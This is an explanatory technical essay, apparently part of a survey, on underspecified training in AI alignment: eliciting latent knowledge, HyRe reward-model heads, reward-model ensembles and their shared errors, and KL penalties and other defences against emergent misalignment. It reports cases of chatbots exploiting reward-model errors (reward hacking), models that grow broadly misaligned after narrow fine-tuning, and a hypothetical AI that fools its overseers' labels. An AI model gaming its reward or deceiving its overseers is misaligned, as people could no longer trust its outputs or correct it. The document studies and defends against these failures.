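When the choice is described this way, anyone can say they want the diamond and not its picture, even if they could never detect the theft in a video. Choosing between descriptions therefore avoids the wrong label in the bottom row of the table above. But it works only if each description matches what its candidate does, and people cannot verify this by observing cases in which they are deceived. Getting an honest description would itself require solving ELK or something close to it.

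Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), argues that much alignment research neglects what he calls the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. The worry for concept extrapolation is that people's choice among the concepts the system had before this change might not carry over to the concepts it used afterwards.

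Soares made a related objection to ELK, that the system's new abilities might come from some process other than gradient descent, and that the reporter might soon be unable to interpret its concepts. Christiano answered that training should update the reporter at every step as the predictor changes. He found the objection too vague to assess without a concrete example of a computation on which the reporter would fail. Others thought he was asking too much, since finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hardest part of solving it.

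Armstrong rejected the description of his method as getting an AI system to ask for labels on ambiguous data, and called such requests a minor part of it. People could also use formal criteria to rule out some candidates, such as those that reward a system for tampering with its own reward signal, or act conservatively when the candidates conflict.

A conservative rule for the vault would approve a plan only if every candidate reporter predicts that the diamond will still be there. If the direct translator is among the candidates, this rule would block the theft in the bottom row without a correct human label. But it would also block safe plans. If each of 20 candidates independently raises a false alarm on 1% of safe plans, the rule rejects 18% of them. With 500 such candidates, it rejects more than 99%.

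## Diverse alternatives in large language models

D-BAT trains several small classifiers, but training several complete language models would multiply an already high cost. Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe) is the main attempt to use diversification at a larger scale. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) attach 100 heads to one large network, then use a few labels to decide how much weight to give each head. Yoonho Lee and Chelsea Finn, who worked on HyRe, had also developed DivDis.

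### Many heads on one reward model

Lee and Finn's group mainly applied HyRe to reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))),

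where r(A) and r(B) are the rewards. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high rewards, or have it write several responses and keep the one with the highest reward.

Preference data can leave open what "better" means. If the preferred response in every training pair is both more detailed and more polite, a model that rewards detail fits the data as well as one that rewards politeness. People also disagree, so a model trained on everyone's choices may not match any one person's preferences. HyRe's heads are meant to capture different interpretations of the same data.

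Each head's output is the sum of a trained part and a fixed part, which comes from a network with frozen random weights. Suppose the correct output for a training example is 1. If two heads' fixed parts give 0.6 and −0.5, their trained parts have to learn to give 0.4 and 1.5. Both heads then output 1 on this example, but on unfamiliar inputs their trained parts may no longer offset the difference between their fixed parts, so the heads can give different answers.

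Unlike DivDis, HyRe has no loss that penalises agreement between heads, so it needs no unlabelled target data during training. Lee and colleagues say that in early experiments such losses often produced diverse but inaccurate heads, though they give no figures. They also acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the heads will stay different.

Adding 100 of these heads to a model with 2 billion parameters increases its parameter count by 550,000, or 0.03%, and its running time and memory use by less than 1%.

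### Reweighting the heads

DivDis keeps the one head that does best on the new labels. HyRe keeps all of them and gives head k the weight

w_k = e^(−L_k) / Σⱼ e^(−L_j),

where L_k is the number of mistakes that head k makes on the labelled examples. The combined model's output is the weighted average of the heads' outputs. Each extra mistake divides a head's weight by e ≈ 2.72, relative to the others.

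Suppose a user labels four pairs of responses, and three heads start with equal weights.

| Head | Mistakes on 4 labels | e^(−mistakes) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.000 | 0.705 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.260 |
| C | 3 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

On a new pair of responses, head A's reward is 1 point higher for the first response than for the second, while heads B and C's rewards are 1 point lower. The average difference is −0.33 with equal weights, so the second response scores higher, but with the new weights it is 0.705 − 0.260 − 0.035 = 0.41, so the first does.

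This update is less sensitive to mistakes in the labels than a procedure that discards every head that gets an answer wrong. Reversing one label changes the ratio between two heads' weights by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4, and later labels can undo the change. Counting mistakes also worked better than using the usual classification loss, which has no upper limit, so one confident error can nearly eliminate a head. On one dataset, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when the weights depended on mistakes, but only to 62.3% when they depended on the loss.

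Averaging across heads also helped. When Lee and colleagues sharpened the weights until nearly all the weight was on one head, accuracy with 20 labels was 92.9%, versus 93.7% with the standard formula.

### Results on preference data

RewardBench is a collection of 27 datasets that test whether a reward model gives the higher reward to the better of two responses. The table shows overall accuracy for three reward models. The last column shows accuracy with the best weights, found using the test answers, so it is an upper limit.

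| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

Adding the heads improved none of the three models until labels were available, so the gains came from the reweighting. These gains were modest, and with one label the second model did worse than its original version. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, that model was still less accurate than the original with ten labels per dataset (74.7% against 77.2%).

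The label counts are per dataset, so five labels means up to 135 in total. HyRe also uses different weights for each dataset, whereas the original models use the same parameters throughout. Adapting to each dataset is reasonable for personalisation, but the labels give HyRe information that its competitors on RewardBench did not have.

The personalisation experiments covered 32 datasets, including some from RewardBench. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across them. Some of the users were artificial. One collection contains ratings of answers written by GPT-4 for readers at five levels of education, and another uses ten invented people, including a one-year-old. These artificial datasets test whether the heads can adapt to different standards, but they are weak evidence about real users.

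A harder test used human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, two goals that often conflict. The table compares HyRe with fine-tuning the reward model on each goal.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.01% | 52.16% |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.34% | 50.90% |
| HyRe, reweighted for helpfulness | 68.44% | 51.21% |
| HyRe, reweighted for harmlessness | 64.24% | 57.66% |
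| Fine-tuned for helpfulness | 73.03% | 32.59% |
| Fine-tuned for harmlessness | 32.06% | 73.30% |

Reweighting HyRe's heads towards harmlessness raised accuracy on that goal from 50.90% to 57.66%, about 30% of the way to the fine-tuned model's 73.30%. Helpfulness fell by only 2 points, compared with more than 30 when the model was fine-tuned for harmlessness. HyRe is therefore a milder adjustment, but either no mixture of the heads was close to the fine-tuned model, or reweighting with the labels did not find it.

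### What reweighting cannot reach

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the combined output always lies between the lowest and highest outputs of the heads. If all 100 heads give response A a higher reward than response B, every weighting also ranks A above B. If that ranking is wrong, more labels would reveal the error but could not correct it.

This may explain the results on WILDS, a set of benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. On four of them, which involve online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs, reweighting changed the score by at most 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads could not express the behaviour needed in these cases.

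Reweighting did help on Camelyon17, a set of tumour images also in WILDS, where it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 75.2%, although results varied by several points between runs. With 4 or 8 labels, HyRe did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels grew, because fine-tuning can create behaviour that none of the heads had.

Many heads do not guarantee wide coverage, because they share almost all their parameters. In HyRe's default design, one layer of 128 trained units reads the large network's output, and each head is a different weighted sum of those units. The fixed random network has the same structure. Most of the 550,000 added parameters therefore belong to layers that all the heads share. If the large network produces the same output for two responses, each head must give both responses the same reward.

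The heads still varied a great deal within these limits. On an average RewardBench dataset, the accuracy of the best and worst heads differed by 73 percentage points. But adding more heads soon brought little benefit. With 20 labels per dataset, average accuracy over ten datasets was 90.9% for 5 heads, 93.0% for 25, 93.4% for 50 and 93.7% for 100.

### Ensembles of reward models share errors

Developers had already combined reward models for a different purpose, to prevent reward hacking. A chatbot trained to maximise a reward model's output can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse. If several reward models have different errors, a response that exploits one model's errors may still receive a low reward from the others.

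Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried two cautious ways to combine the rewards. One takes the lowest of the five, and the other subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average:

R = mean − λ × variance.

If four models give a response a reward of 2 and the fifth gives it −3, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4. With λ = 0.5, the combined reward is −1. If all five wrongly give it 2, the variance is zero and the combined reward is 2.

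The experiments used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement. Both cautious methods prevented reward hacking when the system chose the best of up to 12,500 responses. When the researchers instead trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, the methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot's output probabilities to prevent reward hacking.

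In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Their group included D'Amour and Heller, who had worked on the 2020 study of underspecification. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from different seeds at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy five times, giving 25 reward models per size. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on ordinary held-out data, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

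The models disagreed more when they had to choose the best of many responses. Given 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones as best more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the response that one of them picked, while models from other runs gave it much lower rewards. Fine-tuning with a new seed therefore left some pretraining errors in place.

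An ensemble of reward models with five pretraining seeds was more diverse, and therefore more useful, than one with five fine-tuning seeds. Summaries chosen by the pretraining ensemble beat the original chatbot's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. HyRe's heads all use one pretrained network, so in this respect they resemble the fine-tuning ensemble.

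Reward models pretrained from different seeds still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. The chatbot had moved far from the training data, to responses on which all the reward models made similar mistakes. In the summary task, training with the ensemble of reward models doubled the length of the summaries.

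Results on linear heads, which add little compute, are mixed. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that three linear heads on one network protected against reward hacking about as well as three separately fine-tuned reward models. Both used the same kind of pretrained model, so the comparison does not test the benefit of different pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites another comparison in which ensembles of adapters, small trainable additions inside the network, were more effective than linear heads.

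### How much a larger ensemble adds

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula to show how correlated errors limit an ensemble. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. As J grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

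| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

When models have a correlation of 0.5, increasing their number from five to a hundred adds almost nothing. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar upper limit on an ensemble's accuracy.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the models' outputs alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If five models each give a response a reward of 5, its true quality may be 5, or it may be 3, with every model scoring it 2 points too high. The outputs are identical in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

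There is also a theoretical case for ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the original chatbot's responses, improvements measured by the reward model carry over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models brings the ensemble closer to the true reward when their errors cancel, but it does not remove errors they share.

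Using models from different developers may not be enough either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model to solve school mathematics problems, with the average judgement of four models from different families as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward continued to rise.

### Varied outputs and varied models

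A language model usually draws each word at random from its output probabilities, so it can give many different answers to the same prompt. Sampling many answers takes much less compute than training several models, but it does not provide the same kind of diversity.

Sampling repeatedly from one model can produce different outputs, but it does not find other models that fit the training data, as diversification tries to do. Suppose an animal classifier uses only the background and gives a photograph of a dry field a 60% probability of "cow". If we sample ten answers from it, about six will be "cow" and four "camel". All ten depend on the background, so none shows how a classifier that uses the animal would behave.

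When a user asks for a program, each sampled output can be a hypothesis, because a program is a function from inputs to outputs. Several different programs may satisfy an underspecified request, and sampling searches for them. It does not explore other language models that fit the original training data.

Varied text may not contain varied solutions. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared independent sampling with prompts that ask a model to list several solutions or add new ones to a list. On school mathematics problems, listing raised the share of distinct short phrases (two words or similar), a measure of varied wording, from 44.5% to 73.1% for one 8-billion-parameter model. The calculations also became more varied, but the number of distinct final answers stayed close to one per problem. That is desirable when each problem has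 one correct answer, but it shows that varied wording is weak evidence of variety in what answers claim.

Training for diversity can reward superficial differences between responses. In an experiment in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text, which raised its diversity score without adding another solution.

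### When every sampled program behaves the same way

Some coding tools detect unclear requests by sampling several programs and checking whether they behave differently. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether unclear requests produce different programs. They used three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) and a set of 378 short Python tasks called MBPP. Each task had three altered versions, with descriptions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

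For each description, they sampled up to 25 programs, ran them on the same test inputs, and counted the task as a case of semantic collapse if all the programs gave the same outputs. Between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks collapsed with 10 samples, depending on the model and the type of description, and between 23.8% and 61.6% collapsed with 25. The extra samples cut Qwen3's rate on ambiguous tasks from 73.0% to 23.8%, but cut Claude's rate on contradictory tasks only from 64.6% to 61.6%.

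Collapse does harm only when the shared interpretation is not the one the user wanted. This happened on 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, where every sampled program behaved the same way and was wrong. One original MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude consistently wrote a program that returned the largest number, while the task's tests expected the largest integer.

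This affects tools that ask the user a question only when the sampled programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini, and another language model that knew the intended program answered the tool's questions. On the ambiguous tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. Across five sets of underspecified tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking a question on between 11% and 49.7% of tasks. Some questions also missed the main problem, because the tool could ask only about differences between the programs it had sampled.

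Sampling more programs is a partial remedy. If 1% of the programs a model writes behave differently from the rest, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for 10 samples. More sampling also won't reveal the intended interpretation if the model never writes a program that follows it.

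The researchers used descriptions that others had deliberately made unclear, so the rates may differ for ordinary requests. The three models are also no longer the most capable available.

### Asking for the interpretations directly

Newer models have a similar problem even when the prompt asks them for alternatives. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna translate questions about databases into SQL, the standard database query language.

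Xu and colleagues wrote three versions of each question, two that specified different calculations and one that left the choice open. They tested 204 such sets. One question asks for the average rental price per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of the two daily prices is ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $6/4 = $1.50.

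When a model could answer both specific versions of a question, it returned both interpretations of the open version only 15% to 58% of the time. The models could usually produce the interpretation they left out. In 72% to 94% of the sets where a model missed an interpretation, it calculated that interpretation correctly when asked for it alone.

Xu and colleagues therefore split the task into steps. In their method, Decide-Then-Answer, the model first decides whether a question leaves a choice open, then answers each interpretation in a separate call. The share of open questions for which it returned every interpretation was 29 to 63 percentage points higher than when the model gave one answer, and precision on clear questions did not fall. A single answer normally covers only one interpretation, so this baseline was easy to beat, but the gain did not require a stronger model.

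Two other methods also list interpretations before answering. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model proposes plausible meanings of a question, merges those that would have the same answer, and revises the list as the user replies. In some versions of the method in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026), a model assigns each interpretation a probability. These probabilities work similarly to HyRe's weights, but they come from the model's own estimates instead of a user's labels.

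A model can list only the interpretations it has information about. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the example of a question about *The Jungle Book*, which could refer to either of two films. A model with information about only one film has no basis for treating the question as ambiguous. On average, even the strongest model tested could reach far fewer answers than were valid.

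## Adding secondary objectives to rule solutions out

With diversification, people choose among the solutions after training. A secondary objective makes the choice during training, through an added requirement that some of the solutions fail to meet. It usually takes the form of an extra term in the loss:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_extra(θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L_task measures how badly the model fits the training data, L_extra is larger for solutions the designers want to avoid, and λ sets the weight of the extra term.

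In the linear cow classifier, every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the photographs perfectly. Suppose the designers add a penalty, λw₂², for using the background. For any positive λ, only the pure animal model (1, 0) has zero total loss. Real problems rarely have exact ties, so the choice of λ matters more. If λ is too small, the penalty barely affects the result. If it is too large, training reduces the penalty even when that makes the model less accurate.

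### Specific and generic objectives

A specific objective targets a behaviour or cue that somebody has named, as λw₂² targets the background. A generic objective favours a broad property, such as small weights or little change from an earlier model, so nobody has to name the unwanted behaviour. However, it helps only if the wanted solution has more of that property than the alternatives.

The generic penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²) penalizes large weights of any kind. With this penalty added, the cow classifier's loss is lowest at w₁ = w₂ = 1/(2 + λ). For small λ, this is close to (0.5, 0.5), the model that gives the desert cow a score of zero.

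In the linear model with 10 weights and 3 examples, a specific requirement, such as "the fourth weight must be zero" or "this desert cow must score 1", adds one equation of the form c·w = b. If c is not a weighted sum of the training inputs and the earlier requirements, the equation removes one of the seven free directions. Seven independent equations leave a single model, while six leave one free direction, along which the predictions on some inputs can still take any value. A limit such as w₄ ≤ 0.1 removes no direction, because it only cuts off part of the weight's range.

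Asking for the smallest weights removes all seven directions at once, since exactly one perfect fit has the smallest sum of squares:

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

But preferring the smallest weights doesn't necessarily select the intended solution, because the size of the weights can depend on arbitrary choices of units. If somebody records the cow classifier's background cue as +2 and −2 instead of +1 and −1, a perfect fit requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The smallest weights are then (0.2, 0.4), and the desert cow scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier labels it a camel. If the animal cue has the larger scale instead, the weights for the same photographs are (0.4, 0.2), and the desert cow scores +0.6, so the classifier labels it a cow.

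Naming requirements one at a time scales poorly. The ReLU network described earlier had roughly 900 free directions that change the function, so removing them would take about 900 independent equations. Designers therefore often use a penalty that covers many inputs at once.

### The KL penalty

The most common penalty of this kind compares the model with a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. For a set A of chosen inputs, which I will call anchor inputs, the KL penalty is the average over A of

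KL(x) = Σ p_θ(y | x) log [ p_θ(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ],

where p_θ and p₀ are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. For a language model, y is usually the next word or word fragment.

If the reference model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and a harmful one 10% of the time, and fine-tuning changes this to 50% each, the penalty is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed.

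The formula contains only the outputs on the anchor inputs, so two models that agree there receive the same penalty, however differently they behave elsewhere. In the linear model, the equivalent is to penalise changes in the predictions on a few anchor inputs. A weight change that affects neither the three training predictions nor the anchor predictions does not change the training loss or the penalty, so two independent anchors still leave five free directions. A neural network uses the same parameters for many inputs, so keeping its behaviour steady on some inputs often keeps it steady on similar ones. How far this effect spreads depends on inductive bias, because the penalty measures only behaviour on the anchors.

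The KL penalty falls between a specific and a generic objective. Designers do not have to describe the unwanted behaviour, but they must know where behaviour should stay the same, and the reference model must behave well there.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment has become the main test of whether such penalties can control what a language model learns. Betley and others reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the result.

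The training data are underspecified because a model that behaves badly only in the training domain fits them as well as one that behaves badly everywhere. The goal of the experiments is the narrow solution. The resulting models are not meant to be useful, but a method that can confine a harmful lesson to one subject might also confine other side effects of training.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, used a KL penalty to find the narrow solution. They first fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice without the penalty. The resulting model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

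Mixing in good advice from other domains did not separate bad medical advice from general misalignment. The model still became generally misaligned when one sixth of the examples were bad. Removing the general misalignment took 12 good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

For the KL penalty, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical example as a similar question in another domain, such as finance, with a correct and an incorrect answer. They then trained the model on the bad medical advice while penalising any change in its probabilities on the rewritten examples. The best models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions.

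A score of zero on those questions could be misleading. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also gave no misaligned answers at first, but gave some when the researchers scaled up the changes made by fine-tuning. These models had learned the broad solution too weakly for it to show in their original answers. The models trained with a stronger penalty still gave no misaligned answers after the same scaling.

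### Why training prefers the broad solution

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and broad solutions in three set-ups. One trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. The other two trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) of rank 1 and rank 32. These adapters leave a weight matrix W₀ frozen and add the product of two small trainable matrices, W = W₀ + AB. The rank limits how many independent directions the added change can have.

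In all three set-ups, the broad solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower training loss with smaller changes to the parameters. It was also more stable. The researchers disturbed each solution x with noise y at right angles to it,

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

and the training loss rose more for the narrow solution at every noise level ε.

When the KL penalty was removed from a narrow model and training continued on the bad medical advice, the steering vector and the adapters both returned to the broad solution. The penalty had raised the loss for the broad solution without changing training's tendency to favor it. Further fine-tuning on the same kind of data could therefore undo the protection. The experiment does not show that a narrow model would become broadly misaligned in ordinary use, or after training on harmless data.

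A model that misbehaves everywhere fits medical data better than one that misbehaves only on medical questions, possibly because the narrow model first has to detect that a question is medical, and the usual loss penalises rare failures heavily. Suppose the narrow model detects the context 99% of the time and then gives the training answer a probability of 0.95, but otherwise gives it 0.001. Its average loss is 0.99 × 0.051 + 0.01 × 6.91 ≈ 0.12, while a broad model that always gives the answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.105. But language models detect medical questions easily, so such failures may be too rare to explain the difference.

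Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of efficiency and stability lack a strong theoretical basis. They also did not test whether the measures can predict, before training, which solution a model will learn.

*Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that the preference also depends on the training method. After training on insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B gave 3.4% misaligned answers with low-rank adapters but only 0.3% when all its parameters could change. Their explanation is that a restricted adapter uses a "misaligned persona" already present in the model, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow task directly. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers.

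### Using a small amount of alignment data

In the experiments on medical advice, the researchers could cover many other domains with anchor examples. Azarbal and others studied what happens when such data are scarce. In two settings, they compared seven ways to use a small set of examples of good behaviour.

The first setting used Qwen3-8B, trained on bad medical advice, with about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as the alignment data. The second used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained to find greatest common divisors. In some of its training examples, a user proposed an answer and the assistant confirmed it. The user's answer was always correct, so the model could fit these examples either by confirming only correct answers or by confirming every answer. After training, the model was better at mathematics, but it also agreed with more false claims, including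 some about medicine and capital cities. In the alignment data for this setting, an assistant corrected false claims about capital cities.

The simplest of the seven methods added the alignment examples to the training data. The others were:

- a KL penalty on the alignment examples;
- a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on them;
- training on pairs of better and worse answers;
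- two methods that restrict the adapters;
- gradient projection.

Gradient projection comes closest to the idea of a free direction. If g_T is the gradient of the task loss and g_A is the gradient of the loss on the alignment data, training uses

g = g_T − (g_T·g_A / |g_A|²) g_A.

This removes the part of each step that would change the alignment loss, at least for small steps. The rest of the step can still change behaviour on any input the alignment data do not cover.

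Adding the examples to the training data taught the models to imitate them, but the models were still misaligned elsewhere. Giving the examples enough weight to prevent this reduced performance on the task. The KL penalty did better than the more complicated methods, although every method traded some task performance or general ability for alignment. In the mathematics setting, results varied widely between runs.

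The model stopped confirming false claims about greatest common divisors only when the alignment data included examples on that subject. Examples from more distant subjects did not help, which is what the linear model suggests when the anchors do not cover the inputs of interest.

Azarbal and others saw a similar pattern in a toy task. A Gemma model learned to map points on a plane to colours, with a trigger word that came from one of seven categories. They then reversed the colours for one category, and accuracy on all the others dropped from 100% to zero. Adding examples with a single trigger word from another category restored little accuracy on other words. Adding examples with five words from that category also restored some accuracy on categories missing from the added data.

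A KL penalty may do better than training on the same examples because it carries more information per example. Ordinary training rewards a model for producing the particular words in each example, which another model may have written, whereas the KL penalty keeps all the output probabilities close to those of the original model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers separate evidence that changing only the data can be limiting. AI agents searched for training methods that would improve a model's safety without harming its capabilities. With ordinary fine-tuning and a free choice of data, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap between the model's safety score and the best possible one. Allowing a KL term raised this to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% with no restrictions on the method.

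### Five defences on four criteria

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They judged each defence by whether it prevented broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow task, let it learn harmless tasks, and kept its answers coherent.

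They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security, with 5,400 training examples in each. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

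The defences were a KL penalty, a penalty on changes to internal activations (LDIFS), persona-vector steering, inoculation prompting and the addition of safe examples. Persona-vector steering adds a vector for "evil" to the activations during training:

h′ = h + αe.

The vector e is the average difference between the model's activations when it is prompted to be evil and when it is prompted to be helpful. Developers add e during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the weights less in that direction. Inoculation prompting works similarly, using the training prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant."

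The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures average the published scores over the four harmful datasets. The last column shows accuracy on the hardest level of an arithmetic task with swapped symbols, where "+" might mean division.

| Defence | General answers misaligned | Narrow answers misaligned | General answers incoherent | Swapped arithmetic |
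|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 37.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 39.2% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 38.4% |
| Random safe examples (5%) | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| Selected safe examples (5%) | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 38.5% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the broad misalignment but also much of the narrow learning, and the model could not learn the swapped arithmetic at all. This is partly because Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, while Soligo and colleagues used other domains as anchors. The model therefore had to keep its old answers on the same inputs for which it was supposed to learn new ones. But the penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions in Faroese, which the original model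 could not answer. Accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

Persona-vector steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With strong steering towards "evil", accuracy fell to 38.3%, probably because the vector spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from. With a KL penalty, accuracy still rose to 87.7%.

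The selected safe examples gave the best overall results. The researchers chose examples on which misaligned models had an unusually high loss relative to an aligned model. They also removed refusals, which had made general answers less coherent. At 32 billion parameters, the same 5% of extra data was less effective. On the medical dataset, 7.9% of general answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.4% for steering. But steering also reduced the model's harmful medical answers from 64.3% to 3.2%, so it largely prevented the model from learning the narrow task.

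The table is based on scores from single runs, and measurements of emergent misalignment are sensitive to experimental details. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement about safe examples to the length of the evaluation prompts, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to the length of the training responses. A small difference between two defences in the table is therefore weak evidence that one works better.

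### When the wanted behaviour should spread

A test that rewards narrow learning favours any method that restricts generalisation. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, point out that developers usually want some of what a model learns to carry over to new situations. They therefore trained models on data that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. In one case, the data were dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French, and the goal was a model that answered in French everywhere without becoming misaligned.

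They tested nine such combinations on models from five families. The KL penalty, computed on neutral conversations, had the worst overall balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the other, even though they chose its best strength separately for each combination. This makes sense because the penalty blocks unforeseen changes in behaviour by blocking changes in general, so it applies to answering neutral questions in French just as it does to answering them harmfully.

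Inoculation prompting did better on average, but it requires a prompt that brings out the unwanted trait. It did poorly when a model refused to produce hate speech or when the unwanted trait was a new ability. The suppressed trait can also return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training.

Riché and colleagues' alternative is an inoculation adapter, which learns the unwanted trait from separate examples. They freeze this adapter and attach it while a second adapter learns the task, then discard the first. In one experiment, they trained a model on French text in a cipher that the original model could not write on request. They wanted it to learn French but not the cipher. The model still learned the cipher with inoculation prompting, while models trained with inoculation adapters learned to write French and did not reliably learn the cipher. Averaged over all nine combinations,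 inoculation adapters had the best results, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

### Removing a concept during training

Designers can also restrict the model's internal activations. In Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, researchers choose directions in activation space that represent an unwanted concept. During training, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions. For a single direction v of length 1, the operation is

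h′ = h − (h·v)v.

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the projection gives (0, 4). The model cannot lower its training loss by strengthening the concept, because the projection removes anything the model adds along v. After training, the researchers turn the projection off.

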